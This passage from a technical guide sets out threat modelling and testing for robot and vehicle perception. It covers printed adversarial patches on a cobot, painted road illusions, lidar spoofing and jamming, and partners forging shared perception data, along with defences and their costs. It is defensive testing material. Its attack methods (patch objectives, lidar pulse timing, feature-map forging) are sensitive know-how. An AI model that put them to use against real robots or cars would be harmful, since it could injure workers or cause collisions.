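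- Someone who controls the robot's software can bypass the detector altogether, so making the detector more robust achieves nothing against them.
- Someone who can alter the training data might plant a backdoor, which ordinary tests will probably miss because the trigger is absent.

Existing checklists can leave out entries on this list. Karachristou and Clark use STRIDE, a widely used set of prompts covering spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They identified about fifty threats with it, including replaced sensors, jammed radio links and altered files, but not a misleading pattern in front of a working camera. They don't list a camera among the welding cell's parts, so the omission may be harmless there. But a designer who copied their list for the CELL would miss one of its main threats.

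The threat model should state what the attacker knows. A dishonest partner at the junction usually has a copy of the perception model, so the tests should be white-box. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper has that access but knows nothing about the victim's tracker, predictor or planner. An attacker who had studied those too might do more damage than they measured. The threat model should also say whether the attacker knows the defence. If so, only an adaptive attack, designed with that knowledge, is a fair test.

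A company's secrecy about its robot's design is a poor reason to assume that attackers won't know how the robot works. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent only the product names of three consumer robots and access to the machines. With a human operator guiding it, the agent helped find 38 security flaws.

A threat model needs separate limits on how long the attacker has to prepare an attack and how long they have to carry it out. A dishonest partner may have months to study the model but less than 50 milliseconds to compute each false feature map. Someone in the work cell can print a hundred patterns at home and try them over several weeks, so a tester who tries three patterns in an afternoon has simulated a much weaker attacker. An attacker with money can also buy equipment, hire helpers and, most usefully, get a copy of the victim's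 robot to practise on.

The last decision is how many participants to assume the attacker controls. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, assume that some nearby vehicles are honest, because controlling every vehicle around the victim on a busy road would be impractical and too expensive. Their defence, which compares maps of free and occupied space, depends on this assumption because it can expose a false object only if at least one honest vehicle sees that place.

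Whether the assumption holds depends on how the attacker gains control. If $F$ is the cost of finding a way in and $c$ the cost of using it on each vehicle, controlling $k$ vehicles costs

$$\text{cost}(k) = F + kc$$

When an attacker has to open up and modify each car by hand, $c$ is large, and compromising a second car takes almost as much work as the first. When all the cars have the same software flaw, $c$ may be close to zero. The lawnmower that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined had the same password as the manufacturer's whole fleet, and with it they could reach 267 connected machines. A threat model that assumes only one dishonest partner should therefore include a reason the attacker would stop at one.

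### Why a genuine signature can carry a false message

Message signing and encryption protect data between sender and receiver, but an authenticated insider can change the data before it is signed and encrypted. For example, if the cars in the JUNCTION share finished detections and the attacker owns one of them, the attacker can alter that car's detections before it signs and sends them.

1. The attacker's lidar correctly measures a neighbouring car 3.4 metres to the side of the victim's path.
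2. Software under the attacker's control changes the figure to 2.9 metres.
3. The attacker's car signs the message with its private key and, if the system requires it, encrypts the message.
4. The victim's car decrypts the message. It checks that a recognised authority issued the sender's certificate and that the signature matches the content. Both checks succeed, because nobody has changed the content since step 3.
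5. The victim's car merges the false position with its own data.

The sender computes a signature $\sigma=\text{Sign}(sk, m)$ from its private key $sk$ and the message $m$, and the receiver uses the matching public key to check that $\sigma$ belongs to $m$. The check succeeds for any $m$ that the key's holder signs. A longer key or a stronger cipher doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't have to break either. Zhang and colleagues made this point in 2023 about the security standards for vehicle communication, which protect data only after the sender has packed them into a protocol message.

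Signing is still useful because it keeps out everyone without credentials and ties each false message to a certificate that the authority can later withdraw. If each car can use only one certificate at a time, signing also stops a single car from posing as several witnesses.

A case involving robot vacuums shows how valid credentials can be misused. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) describes how a researcher extracted the digital certificate from one Shark vacuum and used it to control a second one he had also bought. The certificate was genuine, but its permissions were much too broad. The manufacturer fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals had exploited it. Narrower permissions are enough for vacuums, which don't need to command one another, but they can't solve the problem at the JUNCTION because each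 car there needs permission to report other cars' positions.

### What trusted hardware adds

Many devices keep their private key in a protected chip. This stops an attacker from copying the key, but the chip normally signs whatever the car's software sends it, so step 3 still works.

A stronger defence is a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. If the car ran its detector there and signed the result with a key available nowhere else, altered software outside could no longer change 3.4 metres to 2.9. Zhang and colleagues (2023) accept that such hardware could protect perception software but consider it difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from clues such as a program's timing or power use. The junction would also have to ignore data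 from older cars that lack this hardware or accept the risk of using that data.

Trusted hardware also can't verify that the sensor's data are true. If an attacker turns a lidar by 0.6 degrees on its mount, the measured position of every object 50 metres away shifts by about half a metre, and the protected program will process the data and sign the result as usual. Honest partners should notice this error more easily than a false message about one chosen car, because it moves the whole scene. Trusted hardware is therefore useful mainly because it limits the insider to cruder attacks.

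### The record of compromised robots

A threat model that includes an insider should explain how somebody could take control of a trusted robot. Researchers have repeatedly shown ways to do this, but some of their reports are stronger evidence than others. Some describe a demonstration on the researchers' own machine, while others describe a flaw in products that customers already use. An attack that injured somebody would be stronger evidence than either.

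The best-known demonstration of an attack on a cobot dates from 2017. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reports that Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of the security firm IOActive combined six flaws to change a Universal Robots arm's safety settings remotely and disable its emergency functions. They had found nearly 50 flaws in robots from six vendors. Rethink Robotics had fixed its cobots by then, but Universal Robots had not. The case matters for the CELL because the attack reached the settings meant to limit the arm if everything else failed. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports that the firm infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with proof-of-concept ransomware in 2018.

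Much of the recent evidence concerns the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in Bluetooth set-up that let an attacker within radio range take complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the researchers warn that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. The US cybersecurity agency CISA classed exploitation of one of the related flaws as "poc", or proof of concept, in the public vulnerability catalogue entry *CVE-2025-60017* (GCVE, 2025).

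Owners could not count on a quick repair. AHA!, the group that coordinated the disclosure of another of the flaws, published a timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that begins with a first contact in May 2025. In July, Unitree indicated that a fix might take years. The company announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes, but on 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not address this flaw.

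In February 2026, Olivier Laflamme and a colleague published two more ways to take over a Go2. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes their seven days of work on a robot they had bought together. That same month, Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, warned in *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) that someone could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots would trust them. INCIBE knew of no documented way to slip such an update into the normal process, but an owner who wants to cheat may not need to hide it, because the robot is their own.

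Laflamme disclosed another Bluetooth takeover in August 2026, this time of the G1 EDU. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that here, too, control could spread from robot to robot, though he tested this on only two robots in one room. Unitree had already blocked the demonstrated attack in July by adding an ownership check to its cloud service. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Laflamme says that new firmware followed on 1 September, but he hasn't checked that it works. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) does not list the flaw as known to have been exploited.

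The March 2026 study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found 38 security flaws in a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. The exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth connections from anyone in range and exposed commands that included motor control. The researchers report that the assessments took about 7 hours in total using an AI agent, against an estimated 33 hours for human experts. That is a large saving, but 33 hours is far less than the "months" they say the work would previously have taken. They did not measure the times under controlled conditions, and a separate human team needed only about 5 hours to get similar results on the exoskeleton. They also had no working demonstration for two of the flaws. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security products and developed the AI agent. The finding that all three products lacked basic protection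 depends much less on the timing, and is more useful for a threat model.

A broader count, also described by Modern Robotics & A.I., comes from a database of vulnerabilities in robots, drones and their AI software, which the Robotic Hacking Community launched on 2 December 2026. Of the 1,134 flaws assessed, an attacker could exploit 897 over a network or from nearby, and only 8 require touching the hardware. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, an attacker could exploit 167 without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 of the 255 have confirmed evidence of a fix. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but this is its own analysis rather than a count of attacks.

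None of these cases injured anyone, and no attacker is publicly documented to have injured a person through a cobot or shared perception. Surve and colleagues found no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid as of 2025. To show what a deliberate attack could do, IOActive cites an accident at an Alabama factory in which a woman died when an industrial robot restarted. The lack of injuries is reassuring about the past, but less so about systems that hardly anybody has deployed yet. An investigator might also mistake an attack for an ordinary malfunction.

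### Is the insider realistic?

The record supports planning for at least one insider. A stranger can take over a machine that already has a certificate, or buy one and alter its software, without having to persuade an authority to issue a new certificate. Laflamme's week of work and the AI-assisted study both suggest that a small group could do this without a state's resources.

An attacker who takes over a robot must still produce a convincing false message, and Zhang and colleagues showed in 2023 that this is possible. They tested their attacks with three real vehicles, and the false data caused emergency braking and collisions, or situations that would have led to them. However, they had control of the attacking vehicle from the start. The robot takeovers did not involve shared perception, and none of the robots was a car. There is good evidence for each step, but no public case in which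 an attacker took over a robot and then used it to send false perception data.

The record also covers only what a small community has chosen to examine. Victor Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable, so the number of reports can't show that its products are less secure than expensive ones. The same few people also appear repeatedly. Laflamme and Apa, for example, both contributed to the March 2026 study. This is less of a problem than it would be for a survey of opinions, because their findings concern specific flaws that a manufacturer can check.

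### Threat tables for the two examples

The tables below apply the procedure to the CELL and the JUNCTION. "Exclude" means the designer leaves an attacker out of the perception tests, not that the attacker is impossible.

**The CELL**

| Attacker | What they touch | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker or visitor with a printed pattern | Scene | Plan for | Needs no login and only a moment at the bench |
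| Employee who can log in to the controller | Software and safety settings | Plan for | Knows the cell and has a valid reason to be there |
| Intruder on the factory network | Software and safety settings | Plan for if the controller is connected | IOActive changed a cobot's safety settings this way |
| Outside supplier of the hand detector | Training data | Plan for if the buyer cannot inspect the training | Ordinary tests may not reveal a backdoor |
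| Stranger with a radio transmitter | Software | Exclude while all wireless links are off | The attacker has no link to use |
| Dishonest partner robot | Messages | Exclude | The arm accepts no perception data from other robots |
| Person who rewires the emergency stop | Hardware | Exclude | Locks and inspections can help, but a better detector cannot |

**The JUNCTION**

| Attacker | What they touch | Decision | Reason |
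|---|---|---|---|
| Owner or hijacker of one car | Messages | Plan for | Has valid credentials and probably the same model |
| Hijacker of the roadside unit | Messages | Plan for | One takeover affects every car that passes |
| Hijacker of two cars | Messages | Plan for if the cars share software | The second car may cost almost nothing extra |
| Person who places an object by the road | Scene | Plan for | Needs no credentials |
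| Sender without credentials | Messages | Exclude while receivers check signatures | Would have to break the cryptography or steal a key |
| Hijacker of all three partners | Messages | Exclude, but require a fallback | No honest report remains for comparison |
| Intruder in the ego vehicle's own software | Software | Exclude | Could bypass perception and command the brakes directly |

Some of these decisions differ from those in research papers. Zhang and colleagues left physical attacks on sensors out of their 2023 threat model because such attacks threaten any self-driving car, and they wanted to study what sharing adds. That limit is sensible for a paper, but the JUNCTION's operator can't use it because they are responsible for the whole system. The paper's argument about cost is also weaker here than on a busy road, since an attacker needs only three partners to surround the victim with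 false reports. The exclusion therefore requires a fallback in which the ego vehicle can slow down and proceed safely using its own sensors.

Excluding an attacker is justified only while the condition behind the exclusion holds. If a technician switches Bluetooth back on to update the arm, the stranger with a radio belongs in the CELL's threat model again. Security measures can also invalidate an exclusion. Karachristou and Clark give the example of a camera added to recognise authorised users, which also gives attackers a new way into the system. In their procedure, the designer repeats the earlier steps whenever such a change appears.

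## Testing a single robot's cameras and lidar

The threat tables for the CELL and the JUNCTION both include an attacker who can alter only the scene. It makes sense to test one robot against that attacker before testing shared perception, because a robot that misreads its surroundings will send the same error to its partners.

### Printed patches

A detector reports a hand when the image contains enough evidence of one, and a patch can outweigh that evidence. The attacker can give every point on the patch any colour, whereas the perturbations described earlier change each pixel only slightly. To hide a person, the attacker usually searches for the pattern that most lowers the detector's average confidence across many photographs.

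According to *AdvScene* (2026), attackers commonly optimise the pattern over random transformations, as Athalye and colleagues did for their turtle, and avoid colours that printers reproduce badly, so that it still works once printed. They need a printer, a place in the camera's view and a model to optimise against, which may be a surrogate for the victim's. Outside the laboratory, a patch can fail because the victim's model differs too much from the surrogate, or because the robot's other software ignores a brief error.

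### The 2022 cobot experiment

Jia, Poskitt and colleagues tested patches on a complete cobot in *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (2022). A UR10e arm used a camera above its gripper to take a card from a person's hand. YOLO v3, a widely used detector at the time, located the card in each image and sent the coordinates of the card's centre to a server. The server made the arm follow the card while the coordinates changed, and closed the gripper once they had stayed the same for two seconds.

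The attacker in this experiment knew the detector's structure and parameters and how the server turned coordinates into commands. They could stick a patch on the card but could not alter any software. A visitor would rarely know that much, but the engineer who installed the system would. In simplified form, the group looked for the patch $p$ that solves

$$\min_p \sum_i \left[ S_{\text{card}}(x_i,p) + \frac{1}{S_{\text{hand}}(x_i,p)} \right]$$

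where $x_i$ is a training image and the two $S$ terms are the detector's total scores for the areas showing the card and the hand. Lowering the first term hides the card, and lowering the second makes the hand look like something to pick up. The group trained on 50 photographs of different cards and holders, placed the patch at random positions and corrected for differences between the printed and digital colours.

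| Patch | Success on 30 test images | Success in 20 runs on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted (any wrong location) | 100% | 18 (90%) |
| Targeted (the hand) | 23% | 5 (25%) |

The 100% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because it counts any shift of the predicted centre, and the smallest was half a pixel in an image 2,000 pixels wide. The average shift was 445 pixels, though, so most of the errors were large. For the arm, Jia and colleagues define success as hitting the person's hand. That definition doesn't really suit an untargeted patch, which isn't aimed at any particular place, so the five targeted successes are the clearest evidence of contact. In the other 15 targeted runs, the gripper still missed the card. With only 20 runs, the true rate of hitting the hand could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 49%, but even 9% would be unacceptable in a factory.

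The attack had to hold the false location steady because of the two-second rule. If the location had jumped about, the arm would have kept following it without closing the gripper. The rule protects well against random errors but much less against an attacker who knows about it. If the camera delivered 30 frames per second and the patch worked in 95% of them independently, it would work for 60 frames in a row only about 5% of the time. The frames are not independent, because the same pattern is in view throughout and the group had trained the patch to produce a fixed location with enough confidence to pass the server's filter.

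The arm also had 14 built-in safety functions, including an emergency stop and limits on joint position, speed, power and force. These protected people from severe harm during the trials, but the ones the paper lists do not check what the gripper is holding. An arm that approaches a hand slowly and grips it gently stays within these limits. Preventing contact requires a separate check for people, such as a protective distance that does not depend on the card detector. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for hands might have stopped their attack, and that anyone would notice their patch.

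### Covering, clutter and attack

Jia and colleagues compared cards that had a patch with cards that had none. But any sticker covers part of the card and adds clutter, so the optimised pattern may not have caused all of the effect. A tester can measure this with two control patches of the same size, in the same positions. A plain grey patch only covers part of the object, while a random pattern with similar colours and contrast also adds clutter. The random-pattern control matters most, because only failures beyond those it causes are an adversarial effect.

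*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a laboratory test that displayed patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, kept the lighting constant, and used a blank screen and random noise for comparison. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) found that control patches generally reduced detection less than optimised ones, so the pattern caused most of the loss in that case.

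The controls also affect how to calculate the success rate. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) counts only the set $G$ of images in which the detector still finds the object behind a grey patch:

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the adversarial patch makes the detector fail on image $i$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a grey patch hides 20 of 100 hands, and an adversarial patch hides the same 20 and 56 more. The raw success rate is 76%, which includes failures that any sticker would cause. Subtracting the grey patch's 20% gives 56%, which is too low because the pattern could add failures only on the 80 hands that the grey patch didn't hide. The conditional rate is 56/80, or 70%. This is the right figure for judging the pattern, but the raw 76% is a better guide to the worker's risk because it counts every hand the detector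 misses.

### Tests on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide road signs from four car models from some of the best-selling brands in the US. They reproduced three published attacks and prepared each on two surrogate models. Of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two hid a stop sign from one of the cars every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

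One possible reason is that three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even when the researchers had removed it a minute earlier. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, but a fake sign has to work only once. If $p_i$ is the chance of success at moment $i$, and the moments are independent, then

$$P(\text{hide})=\prod_i p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{fake})=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$$

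If a car remembers the signs it detects, a hiding patch must work at every moment, but a fake sign needs to work only once. Over ten moments, a patch with a 90% chance of working at each moment succeeds 35% of the time, while a fake sign with a 10% chance succeeds 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks to allow for this memory, some success rates fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less. Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks it faced, and the only car that missed a sign had it.

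Fake signs have been more effective. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or advertisements but that a detector takes for road signs. Two commercial cars displayed a false speed limit or children-crossing warning in 97% of runs, though this test covered only what the cars showed on their displays. In a separate simulation, the fake signs made a self-driving car stop in all ten runs. Signs made with earlier methods never did, mainly because the car recognised them too late.

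The designer of the cell can use this difference. If a single detection of a hand stops the arm until somebody resets it, an attacker must hide the hand in every frame, but a single false detection also stops production.

Person detectors may be easier to fool, at least when tested without a robot's other software. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a printed patch on a person's clothing had a high success rate across a range of distances and angles. Learned controllers that turn images directly into movements (VLA models) are also vulnerable to patches, but they need different tests.

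### Road art that works from one viewpoint

Some patterns work only from a particular place. In *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025), the attacker paints a stretched picture of a car on the road, and an approaching camera sees it as an upright object. For a camera at height $H$ and an illusion of height $h$ and width $w$ that starts $d$ metres ahead, the painting's length and far-edge width are

$$L=\frac{dh}{H-h}\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{\text{far}}=\frac{wH}{H-h}$$

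To make a camera 1.5 metres above the road see an object 1 metre high and 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 8 metres, an attacker needs a painting 16 metres long and 5.4 metres wide at its far edge. From 30 metres away, the same painting would look like a shape only about half a metre high and almost twice as wide at the top as at the bottom. A vehicle with a higher camera will also see a different shape, so the attacker needs to know roughly how high the victim's camera is.

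Shuvo and Hossain chose their pictures using one detector and tested them on four others in a driving simulator. The attack began to work within about 10 metres and, for three of the four detectors, succeeded in every frame at 7 metres. Between 3 and 9 metres, rain reduced its effectiveness from 0.71 to 0.56, where 1 means success at every distance. At such short range, a car has time only to brake hard, which could cause a rear-end collision. The researchers did not paint a real road, where wear, tyre marks and curvature would distort the picture. A lidar would also measure the painting as flat.

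### False and missing lidar returns

A lidar calculates distance from the time $t$ that a laser pulse takes to return, using $d=ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. A pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds early makes an object appear 15 metres too close. An ordinary lidar cannot distinguish its own echo from another laser's pulse, so an attacker can add false points by sending well-timed pulses. The attacker can also remove an object from the scan by flooding the receiver with pulses, which replaces the true distances with nearly random ones.

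Adding a convincing object is difficult because the attacker must know where the lidar is pointing at each instant. Many recent lidars randomise their timing, which defeats this method. Even against an older lidar, the false points must form a plausible shape. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that blindly replaying earlier attacks created no obstacles in Baidu Apollo's driving software, since the false points covered a much narrower angle than a real car. Removing an object requires less precise timing, but the attacker still has to keep a powerful laser on a small moving target.

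In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) spoofed the lidar of a car travelling at up to 60 km/h from the roadside. They began aiming when the car was about 110 metres away. Against one recent lidar, their removal attack hid a pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, roughly its braking distance at that speed. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time at 20 to 40 metres, so the attack clearly caused the misses in that range.

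A second lidar used pulse fingerprinting, which varies the gap between paired pulses so that the lidar can recognise its own echoes. An adapted attack hid the pedestrian in every frame at 50 to 70 metres, but in only 50% at 20 to 30 metres. At that shorter distance, the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time even without an attack, so the attack added nothing there if "success" means only that the pedestrian went undetected. Lidar tests, like camera tests, therefore need a comparison without the attack.

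Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle driven by the open-source software Autoware.ai. The vehicle stopped for a false wall at 15 km/h and, in another test, hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden at 5 km/h. Both tests used an older lidar, and a person drove the car in the 60 km/h tests. The results make a high-speed crash plausible but do not demonstrate one. The equipment was also expensive and worked only on flat, straight roads.

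Simulation allows much broader comparisons. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Zhang teams cited earlier) added or removed lidar points in real driving recordings and tested nine detectors. Detectors that did better on ordinary data usually coped better with removed points but were more easily fooled by added ones. In the hardest test with a stationary false car, an eight-frame detector reported the car 54% of the time, compared with 32% for a weaker single-frame detector. However, the stronger detector's average precision barely changed, falling from 74.4% to 74.1%. A tester who looked only at that score would miss the attack, because one false car hardly affects an average over thousands of real ones.

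The researchers suspect that this weakness comes from a common training method, in which developers paste copies of recorded objects into other scenes. The method teaches a detector to recognise more objects, but it may also teach it to accept objects where no real lidar would record them. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it by retraining the nine detectors without pasted objects.

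### Attacks on camera-lidar fusion

A robot with both sensors can still be vulnerable to an attack on one of them, depending on how it combines their data. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces paths from lidar attacks to collisions and notes that several require the lidar to dominate the fusion. The one camera-lidar detector in *ATLAS* missed 68% to 100% of the cars whose lidar points the simulation removed, although the attack did not alter the camera images. It did only slightly better than a basic lidar-only detector. These rates include cars that the detector would have missed without the attack, and a single model cannot represent all fusion methods, but the results show that adding a camera does not guarantee protection from a lidar attack.

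Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss an object in 1% of frames and report one that isn't there in another 1%, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for reporting an object | Missed objects | False objects | Effect of controlling one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 0.01% | 1.99% | Attacker can add objects but not hide them |
| Both sensors must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% | Attacker can hide objects but not add them |

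In the CELL, either sensor should be able to stop the arm, since an unnecessary stop is better than an injured hand. The choice is harder for a car at the JUNCTION because sudden braking can also injure people. Learned fusion falls somewhere between letting either sensor trigger a stop and requiring both to agree, and its designers may not know where until they attack each sensor separately.

An attacker can also exploit disagreement between the camera and the lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how a mirror can hide a real object from a lidar or create a false one, without any laser or electronics. The false object doesn't appear in the camera image, and many defences treat this mismatch as a sign of an attack. But a car that ignores every object detected only by its lidar would also ignore a real obstacle that its camera missed. The attacker might instead target both sensors at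 once, but Surve and colleagues found that researchers usually test sensor defences against one type of attack at a time.

### From digital image to moving robot

A digital test is cheap but ignores most of the difficulties an attacker would face. For the CELL, a tester could start there and add the difficulties step by step:

1. Paste patches into recorded images of handovers. Optimise them with full access to the detector and any defence, and keep the strongest.
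2. Print those patches and both controls. Photograph them with the robot stationary, using the same distances, angles and lighting for each.
3. Record video of the prints and run it through the complete software, including the tracker and the stop logic. Count wrong decisions as well as wrong detections.
4. Run the arm with a dummy hand. Record every contact, the smallest distance to the hand and any unnecessary stops, again with both controls and with no patch.

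Between the first two steps, a tester can use *AdvScene*, which places one fixed patch in a digital reconstruction of a real scene. The tester can then change the viewpoint or lighting without taking new photographs.

A good result in one step does not guarantee the same result in the next. Jia and colleagues' targeted patch worked about as well on the arm as on digital images, probably because the researchers had accounted for printing and knew the software. But the attacks that Wang and colleagues reproduced lost most of their effect on unfamiliar cars. A lidar test can follow the same order, starting with simulated points, then aiming a real laser at a stationary lidar, and finally at a moving vehicle. Zhang, Panse and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings still need to be confirmed on real equipment.

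### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training is meant to make the detector itself more robust by training it on examples that an attack has made as difficult as possible. *PBCAT* (2025) applies this method to patches and patterned clothing. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on small photographs, it raised a large network's accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Those attacks changed every pixel slightly, so the figures cannot be applied directly to patches. Still, the drop is a reason for the CELL's designer to measure how many ordinary hands the retrained detector misses.

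Patch removal erases suspicious areas of an image before passing it to an unchanged detector. Ma and colleagues tested three such defences against their fake signs. NutNet reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections but let the attack succeed 83% of the time. SAC reduced the attack's success rate to 58%. Fake signs are especially hard for patch removal to handle because they resemble ordinary pictures.

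*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that NAPGuard worked well against more conspicuous printed patches across different distances, angles and light levels. Another defence, PAD, tended to mistake people for patches and erase them from the image. This would be dangerous in the CELL because PAD could erase the worker even when there is no attack. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that an attack covering a much larger area, a single patterned outfit, defeated several defences in physical tests.

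Lidars can reject false pulses before they become points. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, built a lidar chip for pulse pairs with a random time gap $\Delta t$ and a random ratio of strengths $r$. It is designed to accept an echo only if the measured values $\Delta\hat t$ and $\hat r$ are both close to what it sent:

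$$|\Delta\hat t-\Delta t|\le\tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat r-r|\le\epsilon$$

Here $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the permitted errors. An attacker who floods the receiver will sometimes match the gap by chance, but will rarely match the ratio as well. Under a removal attack, 73% of measurements survived with the check and none survived without it. When there was no attack, all measurements succeeded. However, Nonaka and colleagues applied the strength check afterwards to data from two separate scans, so they have not shown that the chip can do it in real time. They also tested only one type of attack, and only indoors. More elaborate fingerprints may reduce a lidar's range, because extra pulses use up the laser power that eye-safety limits allow.

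A cross-check compares one sensor with another that the attacker cannot easily interfere with. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2026) uses a robot's motion sensors to detect when false lidar points have shifted its estimate of its own position. Position estimates from motion sensors drift over time, so a strict limit on the difference between the two estimates raises false alarms on long journeys, while a loose one misses small shifts.

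Flooding a lidar is easier to notice because the points become visibly random, but the robot still can't see the pedestrian. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the corrupted points no longer contain enough information to recover the scene, so it uses the receiver's full signal to reconstruct them. A robot that has only the points should slow down or stop, even though this lets an attacker with a laser halt it.

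## Testing perception shared between robots

A car at the junction could pass every test of its own camera and lidar and still brake for a vehicle that doesn't exist, because a partner reported one. A malicious partner only has to change the data it sends, without using a printed pattern or laser. How hard that is depends on what data the partners exchange.

### What a dishonest partner can forge

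Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked all three fusion levels in the same simulated traffic. In 300 scenarios the attacker tried to make the victim detect a car that wasn't there, and in another 300 it tried to hide a real one. The first attack succeeded if any detected box overlapped the chosen location, and the second succeeded if no box did.

| Fusion level | Adding a car | Hiding a car |
|---|---|---|
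| Early | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Late | 98.7% | 0.3% |

With late fusion, an attacker can easily add a fake car by sending a box for it. Leaving a real car out of the attacker's own list doesn't hide the car while another participant still reports it. A robot that accepts an object from either of two sensors is similarly vulnerable to added objects but not hidden ones. In late fusion, the attacker can also change a car's reported position by sending a shifted box with a higher confidence.

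In early fusion, the attacker can work out where its laser beams would hit an imaginary car and replace the real measurements with those points. Hiding a real car is harder, because the honest partners' points still outline it. When the attacker replaced its own view of the car with bare road, the car disappeared only 5% of the time. The rate rose to 87% when the attacker covered the car with points from a shape that the researchers had optimised to lower the detector's confidence.

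In intermediate fusion, the attacker's change must still affect the result after the receiver merges the features from all participants. Suppose each of the four participants at the JUNCTION sends one number, 1 for "car" or 0 for "empty", and the receiver reports a car if the average is above 0.5. The three honest participants send 1. If the attacker sends 0, the average is still 0.75 and the car stays on the list, so the attacker has to send −1 or lower to hide it. A real network merges thousands of such numbers by rules it has learned, so the attacker needs the model's gradients or a second network trained to find the right values. But a feature map isn't limited by the physics of a lidar, which gives the attacker more freedom and may explain why hiding worked best at this level.

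### Working one frame behind

A dishonest partner can't see what the others send in the current frame, so it has to use earlier frames. At ten frames per second, the latest is about 100 milliseconds old, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 1.4 metres in that time.

Sending and receiving messages also takes up part of each cycle. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a cycle lasts $T$ and a message takes $t$ to arrive, an attacker that needs its partners' features has $T-2t$ left for the optimisation. With a cycle of 100 milliseconds and messages that take 10 milliseconds, that leaves 80 milliseconds. On a computer of the kind installed in test cars, one gradient step took 67 milliseconds on average, so the attacker had time for only one step.

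The 2023 attack prepares each change one frame ahead, then moves it to where the target should be in the next frame. Allowing only one gradient step per frame cut the success rate by about 63 percentage points for adding a car and 48 for hiding one. Starting the search from the features of a crude fake car recovered 53 of the 63 points for adding a car, but only 8 of the 48 for hiding one. Refining the same change from frame to frame improved the attack further.

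A test that gives the attacker the current frame, or several seconds to compute, measures a worst case rather than what a partner could do on the road. But slow computation is realistic if it happens beforehand. The two newest attacks in this section each train a small network in advance, which leaves much less to compute during the drive.

### From scattered errors to chosen ones

James Tu and colleagues published the first attack on shared feature maps in 2021. They designed it to cause as many detection errors as possible, anywhere in the scene. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced it, it added about 56 false boxes to each frame and hid about 4 real objects, which lowered AP to nearly 0.01. But it produced the desired error at a chosen place in only 14% to 22% of scenarios. Many of the false boxes lay off the road or faced the wrong way, so a simple check would expose the attack. It also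 relied on partners' data from the current frame.

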